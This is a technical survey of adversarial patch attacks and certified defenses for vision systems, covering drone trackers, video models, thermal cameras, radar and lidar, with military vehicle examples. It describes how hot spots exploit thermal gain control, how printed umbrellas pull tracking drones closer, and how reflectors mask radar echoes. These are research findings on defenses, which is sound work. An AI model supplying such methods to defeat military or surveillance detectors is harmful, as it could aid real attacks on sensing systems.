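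The gray-patch result is a problem for masking defenses because a detector that misses a vehicle with a gray square on it will probably also miss one that is half hidden by an ObjectSeeker mask. Training on partly covered vehicles might help.

Both VisDrone studies left out the smallest objects to ensure there was room for a patch. Shrestha and colleagues removed objects below 0.05% of the image, and Pathak and colleagues removed those below 0.1%, which would have excluded the 45 × 18 pixel car.

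### Military vehicles at up to 4.5 kilometers

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf studied a different attack on more distant targets. They used recordings of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 meters. Although they call their pattern a patch, it is a faint overlay on the whole frame that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. An attacker cannot print it and would need access to the camera or its data stream.

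They calculated the overlay from thermal recordings made in daylight at 1,500 meters, then tested it at the other distances.

| Distance | Mean average precision, no attack | Mean average precision, with overlay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on the average over all distances. At 4,500 meters the detector missed most vehicles even without an attack, so the missed vehicles cannot be certified.

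Patch certificates don't cover an overlay that changes every pixel, and median smoothing covers only much smaller changes. On an 800 × 800 pixel color image, such an overlay can have an L2 norm of about 43, roughly 120 times the limit that Chiang and colleagues certified. The defender has to protect the camera and its data link by other means.

### Defenses for drones without a certificate

Pathak and colleagues designed a defense light enough for a drone's computer. They trained a small network, with about 1.2 million parameters, to restore the part of the vehicle behind a patch before the image reaches the detector. The training used ordinary textures pasted onto vehicles, so the defense needs no information about the detector or the attack. It lowered the attack's success rate from 84% to 59% and added only about 4% to the processing time.

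More than half of the attacks still worked, even though the patches were designed to fool only the detectors, not the restoring network. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that patterns unlike the training textures will probably get through. Their physical test used 1:50 scale toy cars photographed from up to 6 feet away, equivalent to about 90 meters for real cars.

Another approach is to look for the patch itself. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten trained a detector to find ten published patterns in satellite images, and it reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.999. He concludes that such patches may not count as camouflage, since they reveal that someone is trying to hide something. But the test images contained the same ten patterns as the training images, so the result doesn't show that the detector would find a new one. Adhikari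 and colleagues' less colorful patch may be harder to spot, though it was much less effective at hiding aircraft.

Wang and colleagues got less encouraging results with PAD, which looks for patches without learning particular patterns. In one of their aerial examples, PAD found only one of two patches, and the car detector missed even the car whose patch PAD had covered. They suggest that the patches look less unusual because they are smooth and there are construction sites in the background.

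Their own defense, ARMOR, changes how the detector learns. They black out everything outside the cars' boxes in some of the training images and put patches of random pixels on the cars. They then add the original images again, because a detector trained only on black backgrounds reports many false cars. The method needs no extra labels or extra computation in flight.

In tests on 63 images from one street camera, the average detection confidence for cars was 0.92 without an attack and 0.62 with a patch designed against ARMOR. The other defenses scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against patches designed for the detector they shared. With printed patches designed for the undefended detector, ARMOR averaged 0.75, and a detector with ordinary training on the same street averaged 0.38.

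Confidence under the designed attack had a standard deviation of 0.20, so some cars probably fell below the usual threshold of 0.5 and were missed. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack, the strongest version lowered even the average to 0.48. In blurred images without patches, ARMOR's confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary training.

ARMOR's training might also help ObjectSeeker's certified defense, because the detector has to recognize vehicles next to large blank areas. A developer could test this by training a detector with and without ARMOR's training and comparing ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VisDrone, using patches that cover a fixed share of each vehicle.

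## Do the guarantees carry over to video and tracking?

A drone following a truck films it many times per second, so missing the truck in one frame does little harm if the detector finds it in the next few. A tracker is software that joins the detections from successive frames into a track, a record of one object's path. ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard certify single images, and nobody appears to have published a patch certificate for a whole track. We can still work out what single-frame certificates imply for a track.

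### How a tracker confirms and drops an object

Detectors often report false objects, so a tracker doesn't trust a single detection. Under the common M-of-N rule, described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), it confirms a new track only after M detections in the last N frames. A typical tracker does the following in each frame:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be, based on its earlier motion.
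2. It matches the new boxes with these predictions, usually by overlap or distance.
3. It starts a tentative track for each box that matches nothing.
4. It confirms tentative tracks that have enough matches and deletes tracks that have gone too long without one.

The settings for confirming and deleting tracks vary. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses three detections in four radar scans. The highway camera system in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track once it has five matches and is at least half a second old. It deletes a confirmed track after half a second without a match and a tentative one after 0.2 seconds.

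With a three-of-four rule, an attacker can therefore prevent confirmation by hiding a vehicle in only every second frame.

### From certified frames to a certified track

Suppose a tracker needs detections in three of five frames, and ObjectSeeker certifies a truck in frames 1, 3 and 4. Each certificate covers every patch that the threat model allows in that frame, so the detector will return a "truck" box in at least these three frames even if the attacker moves or changes the patch between frames. An operator who only needs to know that a truck is somewhere in the picture could rely on this count alone.

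A track also requires the tracker to match the three boxes with each other. A certificate with T = 0 doesn't ensure this, because any box that touches the truck satisfies it. In the earlier example, a patch in the middle of a 200-pixel-long truck left 60 pixels visible at each end. If the detector recognizes only the left end in frames 1 and 4 and only the right end in frame 3, the boxes from frames 1 and 3 don't overlap. The tracker then has one tentative track with two detections and another with one, so it confirms neither.

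A guaranteed IoU is more useful. Let A and B be the boxes from two frames, and G the true box of a truck that has not moved between them. Then

IoU(A, B) ≥ IoU(A, G) + IoU(B, G) − 1.

If each box is only guaranteed an IoU above 0.5 with the truck, the threshold in ObjectSeeker's stricter tests, the right side is just above zero, so the boxes may barely overlap. If the tracker requires an IoU of 0.3 between boxes, each certificate has to guarantee at least 0.65. The earlier truck, with a guaranteed IoU of 0.72, meets this condition, since 0.72 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.44. But if the truck moves 20 pixels along its length between the frames and the tracker doesn't correct for the motion, the guaranteed IoU falls to 0.26, below the required 0.3.

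False boxes are another problem, because ObjectSeeker's certificate doesn't limit them. If a false box is closer to the truck's predicted position than the real one, the tracker may match it to the track and follow it away from the truck. A tracker could keep every plausible match as a separate track so that the real path is always among them, but the number of false tracks may then grow quickly.

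Finally, the certified frames must not be too far apart. On a computer that runs the detector 60 times per second, ObjectSeeker produces one result every two seconds. The highway system would delete every track before the next result arrived.

### Why frame results cannot be multiplied

ObjectSeeker certified 18% of VOC objects against a patch on the object. Video frames are not independent chances to certify a truck, because the same patch, viewing angle and background recur from frame to frame. A truck that is too small to certify in one frame is probably too small in the next. If all 30 frames of a clip are practically identical, the share of trucks with a certificate in at least one frame stays at 18%. If the frames were independent, that share would be 99.7%, since the chance of having no certificate in any frame would be 0.82³⁰, or 0.3%.

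The error can go in either direction. Under a three-of-five rule, 4.4% of trucks would qualify if certification were independent across frames, and 18% would if all five frames were identical. An average of 18% per frame is compatible with any share from 0% to 30%. The share is 0% if no truck has more than two certified frames, and 30% if that proportion of trucks has exactly three and the rest have none. A tester therefore has to run the verifier on clean, labeled video and count the vehicles that meet the rule.

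Dependence can also help the defender. A printed patch stays in the same place on the vehicle, so the attacker can't choose the best position anew for each frame. In this example, the attacker can attach one patch to the hood, the door or the cargo bed:

| Patch position | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Certified frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 3 |
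| Door | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Cargo bed | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

No frame has an ordinary certificate, because each has a patch position for which detection isn't guaranteed. But wherever the attacker attaches the patch to the truck, the detector is guaranteed to find the truck in at least three frames. ObjectSeeker's verifier already checks each position separately, so it could count the guaranteed frames for each attachment point, given the location of each part of the truck in each frame.

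### When the camera approaches its target

A patch fills a larger share of the image as the camera approaches, so a certificate that defines patch size as a share of the image holds only over a limited range of distances. The table is based on a 1 × 1 meter patch on the side of a truck 6 meters long and 2.5 meters high. The camera takes 620 × 620 pixel images, and the width of the scene equals the distance to the truck.

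| Distance | Truck in the image | Width of the patch | Share of the image | Share of the truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 37 × 16 pixels | 6 pixels | 0.01% | 6.7% |
| 60 m | 62 × 26 pixels | 10 pixels | 0.03% | 6.7% |
| 20 m | 186 × 78 pixels | 31 pixels | 0.25% | 6.7% |
| 10 m | 372 × 155 pixels | 62 pixels | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 8 m | 465 × 194 pixels | 78 pixels | 1.6% | 6.7% |

A certificate against a patch covering 1% of the image can hold only when the drone is between 10 and 60 meters from the truck. Beyond 60 meters, the patch, a 62-pixel square, could hide the whole truck. At 54 km/h, the drone crosses the 50 meters between these limits in 3.3 seconds. ObjectSeeker produces one result every two seconds, so the drone gets at most two results, too few for a three-of-five rule.

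If the defender specifies the patch's size in meters and converts it to pixels for each frame, the certificate has to cover only a 6-pixel patch at 100 meters. At that distance, however, the truck may be too small for the detector to recognize from only part of it.

### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

A tracking drone can fail without losing its target. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks single-object trackers, which receive one picture of the target and search for it in later frames. The drone keeps its distance by holding the tracking box at its original size. When a person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern, the tracker draws a smaller box, and the drone flies closer to compensate.

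In one test, Xie and colleagues designed patterns with full knowledge of four trackers. For safety, an operator carried the drone by hand toward the umbrella until the tracker's bounding box returned to its original size. The runs started from seven distances between 6 and 12 meters. All the patterns brought the drone within 9 meters in every run, but some runs started within that distance. Two patterns designed to keep working at close range brought it within half a meter every time. Their effect grew as the drone approached because the camera could resolve more of the pattern.

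They also flew three commercial drones ten times each without knowing how the drones' trackers worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started from 12 meters and came within 9 meters in six flights and within 6 meters in three, but never within half a meter. The DJI Neo came within half a meter in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight, though both normally follow a person from only about 2 meters away. Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on all three drones.

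A certificate with T = 0 would not prevent this attack, because the small box may still touch the person. A higher T would limit how close the drone can get. If the box is certain to cover more than a share T of the person in every frame, and the drone keeps the box's area constant, the drone can't come closer than √T times its starting distance. For a drone that starts at 12 meters, the limit is 8.5 meters for T = 0.5 and 4.8 meters for T = 0.16. However, Xie and colleagues know of no certified defense for single-object trackers.

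Defenses that look for inconsistent behavior over time did not reliably stop the attack. PercepGuard, which checks whether a box moves and changes size like an object of its class, raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the basic version and 2.8% against a version designed to evade it. For VOGUES, which also checks the person's pose and whether a detector agrees with the tracker, the rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%. An ordinary umbrella set off VOGUES in 66.3% of cases, more often than the evasive version did, so an operator would learn little from its alarms.

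### Models that process several frames at once

Some models take a short clip as a single input, for example to recognize an action. A patch then occupies a region in each frame, and these regions form a tube through time. A masking defense has to cover the whole tube, because a patch left visible in one frame may still influence the result.

The number of masks needed depends on how the patch can move. The table covers PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking on a clip of 16 frames, each 224 × 224 pixels, with a patch 32 pixels wide. Each prediction processes the whole clip.

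| Movement of the patch | Masks | Predictions for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36, each 64 pixels wide | 666 |
| Any path, up to 2 pixels per frame in each direction | 36, each 89 pixels wide | 666 |
| Straight line at one of 25 known velocities | 900, each 64 pixels wide and moving | 405,450 |
| A different place in every frame | 36¹⁶, about 8 × 10²⁴ | about 3 × 10⁴⁹ |

In the second row, the patch drifts at most 30 pixels over the clip, so it always stays inside a square 62 pixels wide. The defender can treat this square as the patch, but each mask then hides 16% of the picture instead of 8%. Moving masks hide less, but the defender needs a set of them for each of 25 velocities (five horizontal speeds combined with five vertical ones). They also work only if the patch is in the picture from the first frame.

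Unlike a printed patch, a patch edited into the video can jump anywhere in the scene from one frame to the next. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) found that effective patches don't have to appear in consecutive frames. If the attacker can change only one frame, as in the One Frame Attack tested in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (2024), the defender can blank out whole frames instead, which takes 16 masks and 136 predictions. Video compression complicates all these cases because it can spread a patch's effect beyond the tube.

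Lyu and colleagues name video as a possible extension of CertMask. Their geometry could help count the masks, but in a video version, as in the original, covering a patch would not guarantee that the model returns the correct label.

### What the existing certificates over time prove

Published guarantees for video classifiers cover threat models other than patches and camouflage. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) studies how much the optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between frames, can change before the label may change. *NNV3* (2026) can prove that a video classifier keeps its label for every change within a specified set. In principle, that set could be all the changes a patch with known limits can make, but the tool's developers describe the size of video inputs as a significant obstacle.

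Other work certifies control policies, which turn observations into actions. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) divides the system into a network that estimates the state from observations and a policy that acts on the estimate. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) combines certified perception with a controller that adapts to uncertainty. Certifying control matters for a drone because an error in one frame changes where it flies and therefore what it sees next. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) proposes measuring such lasting effects by removing the patch partway through a robot's task and testing whether the robot can still finish from the position it has reached.

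*CertVLA* comes closest to a patch certificate over time. It checks the masks each time a robot's control model chooses its next movements, and certifies a run only if every check passes. Masking usually changes the movements at least slightly, so the system accepts small differences. It sets the tolerance by measuring these changes in runs without an attack.

In a certified run, every movement is within this tolerance of one the model would have chosen from a masked image without the patch. The patch may move between checks, but it must fit inside a square of fixed pixel size in each camera view. A robot that approaches the patch can therefore lose the guarantee, just as a drone can. Certifying a larger square lowers the share of certified runs.

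The proof doesn't show that the robot completes its task unless we also assume that every run with such small differences succeeds. In ten trials with a real robot arm, a patch lowered the success rate from 90% to 40%. With the defense, the robot succeeded in 60% of trials, and 30% were both successful and certified. In simulation, the average share of runs under patch attacks that were both successful and certified ranged from 61.75% to 94%, depending on the control model. These percentages come from particular attacks, so they aren't lower bounds.

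### Video defenses without a certificate

Uncertified defenses can use the similarity between frames to save time. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) searches selected key frames for small areas with unusually strong features and tests whether hiding them changes the result. It then uses optical flow to predict where the patch will be in the frames between. Under attack, this raised mean average precision from 0.03 to 0.66. But if the system misses the patch in a key frame, the following frames remain unprotected too. The attacker also controls some of the pixels used to calculate the motion.

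Applying an image defense to every frame can make an attack more effective. In the 2023 study of patches on video, LGS and digital watermarking did this by damaging the clean video, and neither stopped the attack.

Other methods look for signs of an attack across many frames or clean the tracker's input. *USAD* (2026) compares 40-frame clips statistically, because small changes in individual frames add up to a clearer signal. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024) adds a network that protects the tracker's original picture of the target and the area it searches. For robots, *RECLAIM* (2026) uses the control model's attention to decide what to hide, and rechecks the decision as the robot moves.

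One paper, *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani, 2025), claims provable robustness for tracking. It reports 74.63% "robust provable accuracy" for its detector Ad_YOLO+, defined as the share of results with a mathematical guarantee. However, it gives neither a proof nor an algorithm that checks all allowed patches. Gu et al. train a YOLOv5 detector to recognize adversarial patches as an additional object class, then test it on particular patches, including in a flight and driving simulator.

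Gu and colleagues found that "provable" accuracy fell when they used patches generated from other image collections, and the detector failed to recognize some of these patches. A certificate covers every pattern within the stated size, so it can't depend on which images the attacker used to design the patch. The 74.63% is therefore only accuracy under the tested attacks, not a certificate of the kind they define.

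## Do the guarantees carry over to thermal and radar images?

Every patch certificate described so far assumes that a local change in the scene stays local in the array of numbers that the model receives. The arrays with and without the attack must be identical outside some region that the threat model allows. Automatic exposure and video compression can break this condition even in visible-light cameras.

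The proofs do not depend on what the pixel values measure. PatchCleanser requires only a function that turns an array into a label, and column smoothing only counts the columns a patch can touch, so both run unchanged on thermal images, which have one value per pixel instead of three. But their guarantees may not hold, depending on how the sensor produces the array.

### Heat instead of paint

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, so a surface's brightness in the image depends mainly on its temperature and its emissivity, which is how strongly it radiates compared with an ideal emitter at the same temperature. Ordinary paints of different colors have similar emissivities, so stripes like those on the Russian trucks should be much fainter in a thermal image, although sunlight warms black stripes more than white ones. According to *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard,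 Kels and Koch, 2026), mid-wave cameras (about 3–5 micrometers) also pick up a lot of reflected sunlight during the day, while long-wave cameras (about 7–14 micrometers) record mostly emitted heat.

To fool a thermal detector, an attacker has to change the temperature or emissivity of a surface. A heated element warms the material around it. Many uncooled sensors also react slowly, so a moving hot spot leaves a trail in the image. Both effects make the patch appear larger than its physical outline, and the defender has to certify against the larger size.

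### How one hot spot changes every pixel

Thermal sensors typically record 14 or 16 bits per pixel, but many detectors expect 8-bit images with 256 brightness levels. Automatic gain control makes the conversion and adapts it to each frame. Das, Matthies and Daftry (2020), in *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras*, describe a simple version, which maps a raw value I to

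I′ = (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min),

where I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the frame. The table applies this to an image of four pixels and multiplies the result by 255. The attacker controls only the last pixel.

| | Road | Wall | Truck | Attacker's pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature without an attack | 10 °C | 14 °C | 20 °C | 12 °C |
| Brightness without an attack | 0 | 102 | 255 | 51 |
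| Brightness with a hot spot of 95 °C | 0 | 12 | 30 | 255 |
| Brightness with a cold spot of −5 °C | 153 | 194 | 255 | 0 |

The hot spot lowers the truck's brightness from 255 to 30 and its contrast with the wall from 153 levels to 18. A mask over the attacker's pixel hides the hot spot, but the other three pixels are still 0, 12 and 30 instead of 0, 102 and 255. The proof fails because it requires the masked images with and without the attack to be identical.

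The lost contrast may be impossible to recover. Suppose a 14-bit camera, with 16,384 raw levels, films a scene that spans only 300 of them. If a hot spot stretches the range to all 16,384, each level in the converted 8-bit image covers 64 raw levels, so the rest of the scene gets about five shades.

Many cameras use a more complex method called plateau equalization, which gives more brightness levels to common temperatures, up to a limit. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that this method behaves much like the simple formula when temperatures in the scene vary widely. A heat source then lowers the brightness of other objects. On a dataset of thermal driving images, this reduced mean average precision for pedestrians by up to 50%, and by 45% for models that combine thermal and visible-light images.

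They also tested real cameras on a moving car. At speeds up to 40 km/h, detectors missed up to 100% of pedestrians, and up to 91% of attempts to create false obstacles succeeded. Some false obstacles appeared minutes after the attack ended, because heat had disturbed the camera's periodic recalibration. Others were reflections inside the lens, which usually count as a second patch, as they do in visible light.

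Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose changes to the signal processing that reduced the 50% drop to 4%. This is a test result, not a guarantee.

### Masking before gain control

The defender can restore the proof by masking the raw data first and calculating the minimum and maximum from only the visible pixels. In the four-pixel example, if the mask covers the attacker's pixel, the other three are scaled to 0, 102 and 255 with or without the hot spot. PatchCleanser's proof then holds because it allows any function to be run on each masked image, including one that applies gain control. The same change works for ObjectSeeker, and column smoothing can rescale each column separately. Masking first does not work for PatchGuard with BagNet or for PatchCURE, because both calculate features from the unmasked image.

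This solution requires access to the raw data. According to the 2022 paper *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets*, automatic detection and tracking systems use the sensor's raw output, which suggests that such access is normal. The manual for one security camera by FLIR, a manufacturer of thermal cameras, also states that the camera analyzes frames before gain control. However, Lenhard and colleagues found frame-by-frame gain control in the vast majority of public infrared datasets for drone detection, and it is generally impossible to undo. A developer who trains on these adjusted datasets gets a detector for adjusted images and cannot use the datasets to test raw-data masking.

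Military equipment also uses gain control. *Scene-based algorithm for improved FLIR performance* (Gruben, Neiswander and colleagues, 2000) describes how the LITENING II targeting pod uses plateau equalization to improve the picture for a human viewer. A buyer therefore has to ask whether the detector receives the image before or after equalization.

Das and colleagues mention a simpler remedy, switching gain control off and setting a fixed temperature range. This prevents a local change from affecting the rest of the image but reduces contrast. With a range of 80 °C, a truck 2 °C warmer than the road differs from it by only 6 of 255 levels, compared with 51 if the range is 10 °C.

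Camera settings can also limit the attacker's influence. FLIR's *Why does a thermal image suddenly turn bright or dark* recommends slowing the gain control, but a hot spot that stays in view will eventually have its full effect. Another FLIR guide describes a setting that reduces the influence of unusually hot or cold objects. If the camera ignores the hottest 2% of pixels when it sets the upper limit, a patch covering 1% of the image can move that limit only within a range. The range runs from the value that 3% of pixels in the clean image exceed to the value that 1% exceed. The defender could then try to certify every gain in that range, as with automatic exposure.

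### Physical attacks on thermal detectors

The published physical attacks mostly try to hide people. An early example is Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*. In recorded video, their heated board lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 by 34.5%, according to a survey by Aaryan and Zhou (2026), *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*

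Later attacks used insulating clothing. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a calculated pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 64.6%, compared with 28.3% for a random pattern and 22.8% for clothing that was insulated all over. The calculated pattern was thus far more effective than hiding more body heat. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that patterned clothing also succeeded against the newer YOLOv9 detector in 80.11% of cases indoors and 76.85% outdoors, compared with 26.53% and 23.03% for random patterns.

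Adding a visible-light camera does not necessarily stop such attacks. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that one set of clothing evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images. The test used 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos.

A heated board can count as one patch, but clothing patterned all over raises the same problems as full-coverage camouflage. The results also provide little evidence about trucks, which have hot engines and exhausts but much cooler cargo beds.

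Nobody appears to have published a patch certificate for thermal images. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) describes itself as the first study of defenses against infrared patches, and its defense is empirical. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) found that most research on patch defenses still dealt with visible light.

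Adversarial training helps to varying degrees. In digital tests, it lowered the success rate of one insulating patch from 93.6% to 64.6%, according to *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023). In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), it lowered another patch's success rate from 86.21% to 28.16%, but the rate rose to 36.89% when the attacker recalculated the patch for the retrained detector.

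Many small thermal targets could not be certified because detectors already miss them. The best of Lenhard and colleagues' thermal detectors missed more than 40% of the drones in their tests without an attack. Misses were more common when the drones were very small or had nearly the same temperature as the background.

### How radar forms an image

A radar sends out radio pulses and records their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, with one microsecond corresponding to 150 meters. If the object is moving toward or away from the radar, the phase of its echo shifts from pulse to pulse at a rate that gives its speed. A Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, turns these recordings into a range-Doppler map, a grid with distance on one axis and speed on the other.

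A range-Doppler map does not show direction. Two objects in the radar beam share a cell if they have the same distance and speed, even when they are far apart sideways. An attacker's reflector can therefore cover a truck's echo without being near the truck.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images the ground by sending pulses from many points along the path of an aircraft or satellite. Software combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, so each pixel depends on many pulses. The software finds an object's position across the flight path from the echo's delay, and its position along the path from how the echo's phase changes as the radar passes.

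Both methods spread an echo over multiple cells because the radar records only for a limited time and over a limited band of frequencies. The processed echo has a main peak surrounded by weaker ones, called sidelobes. Without extra filtering, sidelobes x cells from the peak reach about 1/(πx) of its amplitude. If a metal reflector's echo has 100 times the amplitude of a truck's, its sidelobes ten cells away still have about three times the amplitude of the truck's echo. In a SAR image, sidelobes can form a bright cross that extends far beyond the reflector. Filters can make them much weaker but do not remove them completely.

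Motion causes other errors. SAR processing is normally designed for still ground, so it puts a moving object in the wrong place along the flight path. The shift is roughly the distance to the object times its speed toward the radar, divided by the radar's speed. If an aircraft flying at 200 meters per second images a truck 10 kilometers away that is moving toward the radar at 5 meters per second, the truck appears about 250 meters out of place. A vibrating or rotating reflector can leave a streak in the image.

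A transmitter gives the attacker the most freedom because it can send back delayed or frequency-shifted copies of the radar's pulses, creating echoes at distances and speeds where there is no object.

| Attack | Where the effect appears | Can one mask remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal patch, fixed temperature range | patch and a small area around it | yes, if the mask is large enough |
| Thermal patch, gain control | potentially every pixel | yes, if masking comes before gain control |
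| Stationary radar reflector | bright spot and sidelobes | only approximately |
| Moving or rotating radar reflector | displaced spot or streak, and sidelobes | only approximately, and only if the mask covers the streak |
| Transmitter that returns false echoes | potentially many places | generally no |
| Transmitter that sends noise | potentially the whole map or image | no |

A radar certificate would have to combine a mask for the bright spot with a proof that the model tolerates small changes everywhere else, and none of the certificates described so far does both. The defender could calculate the size of these changes from the strongest reflector the threat model allows. Software that scales the image to its brightest pixel would cause the same problem as thermal gain control.

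### Attacks on radar recognition

The evidence for attacks on SAR recognition comes from digital tests and simulations. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack, although many papers call theirs "physical". They simulated reflectors on and around military vehicles, using images from MSTAR, a US collection from the 1990s. The simulated attacker knew the recognition model but not the radar's viewing direction. Four reflectors fooled the model in 69.1% of cases. PatchCleanser would have to treat them as four patches, which is impractical even without the sidelobes.

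*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense on 500 MSTAR radar images. A generative model produces views of the vehicle from other angles, and a classifier votes on them. The strongest digital attack that made small changes to every pixel reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 90% to 0%, but with ten generated views accuracy was 94.18%. Against three simulated reflections, the defense raised accuracy from 30.51% to 85.63%. These figures are not lower bounds, and an attack designed to mislead the generative model might reduce accuracy further.

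Brignac and colleagues also tried randomized smoothing, a counterpart of median smoothing in which a classifier votes on noisy copies of the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the result of the vote stays the same under any change to the image whose L2 norm is below a limit, which grows with the noise. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered accuracy on clean SAR images to 28.91%. With a standard deviation of 0.002, accuracy was 99.45%, but even if 99.99% of the votes agreed, the limit would be only about 0.007, too small to cover a change of 0.01 to a single pixel.

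No patch certificate for SAR images seems to exist, and none of the certificates described so far was developed for range-Doppler maps.

### Certificates for lidar and combined sensors

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. Each pulse is a separate measurement, so an object normally affects only the pulses that hit it. The object also removes the points those pulses would have recorded behind it.

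*PointGuard* (2021) certifies point-cloud classifiers by a vote on random samples of the points. It guarantees that the label stays the same if an attacker changes, adds or deletes at most a certain number of points. These points may lie anywhere, so the limit is as strict as with scattered pixels. For the guarantee to hold when an attacker alters 5% of an object's points, each vote can use at most about 13 points. *PointCert* (2023) offers deterministic guarantees for the same task.

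Both systems assign one label to a point cloud and do not search a scene for objects. Tests of lidar detectors are empirical. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that detectors were not generally more robust with a 64-beam lidar than with a 32-beam one. Detectors using the sparser 32-beam data were more vulnerable to deleted points, but the denser data did not prevent attacks that moved points.

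*MMCert* (2024), which describes itself as the first certified defense for models with several kinds of input, samples each input separately and assumes a limit on how many of its elements the attacker can change. If an attacker alters 5% of both a camera image and a thermal image, the 13 elements in each vote have to be split between the two images. For detectors that combine a camera and lidar, *COMMIT* reports a 53.23% gain over single-sensor models against rotation, but this result does not measure robustness to patches.

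The rule for combining sensors determines whether a certificate for one sensor still holds. If the system keeps every box from a certified visible-light detector and only adds boxes from the thermal one, an attack on the thermal camera cannot remove a certified truck, though it can add false ones. If both detectors have to agree, the truck needs a certificate from each. Aaryan and Zhou warn about systems that rely only on the thermal camera when the visible image is dark, since a false heat pattern can then determine the result.
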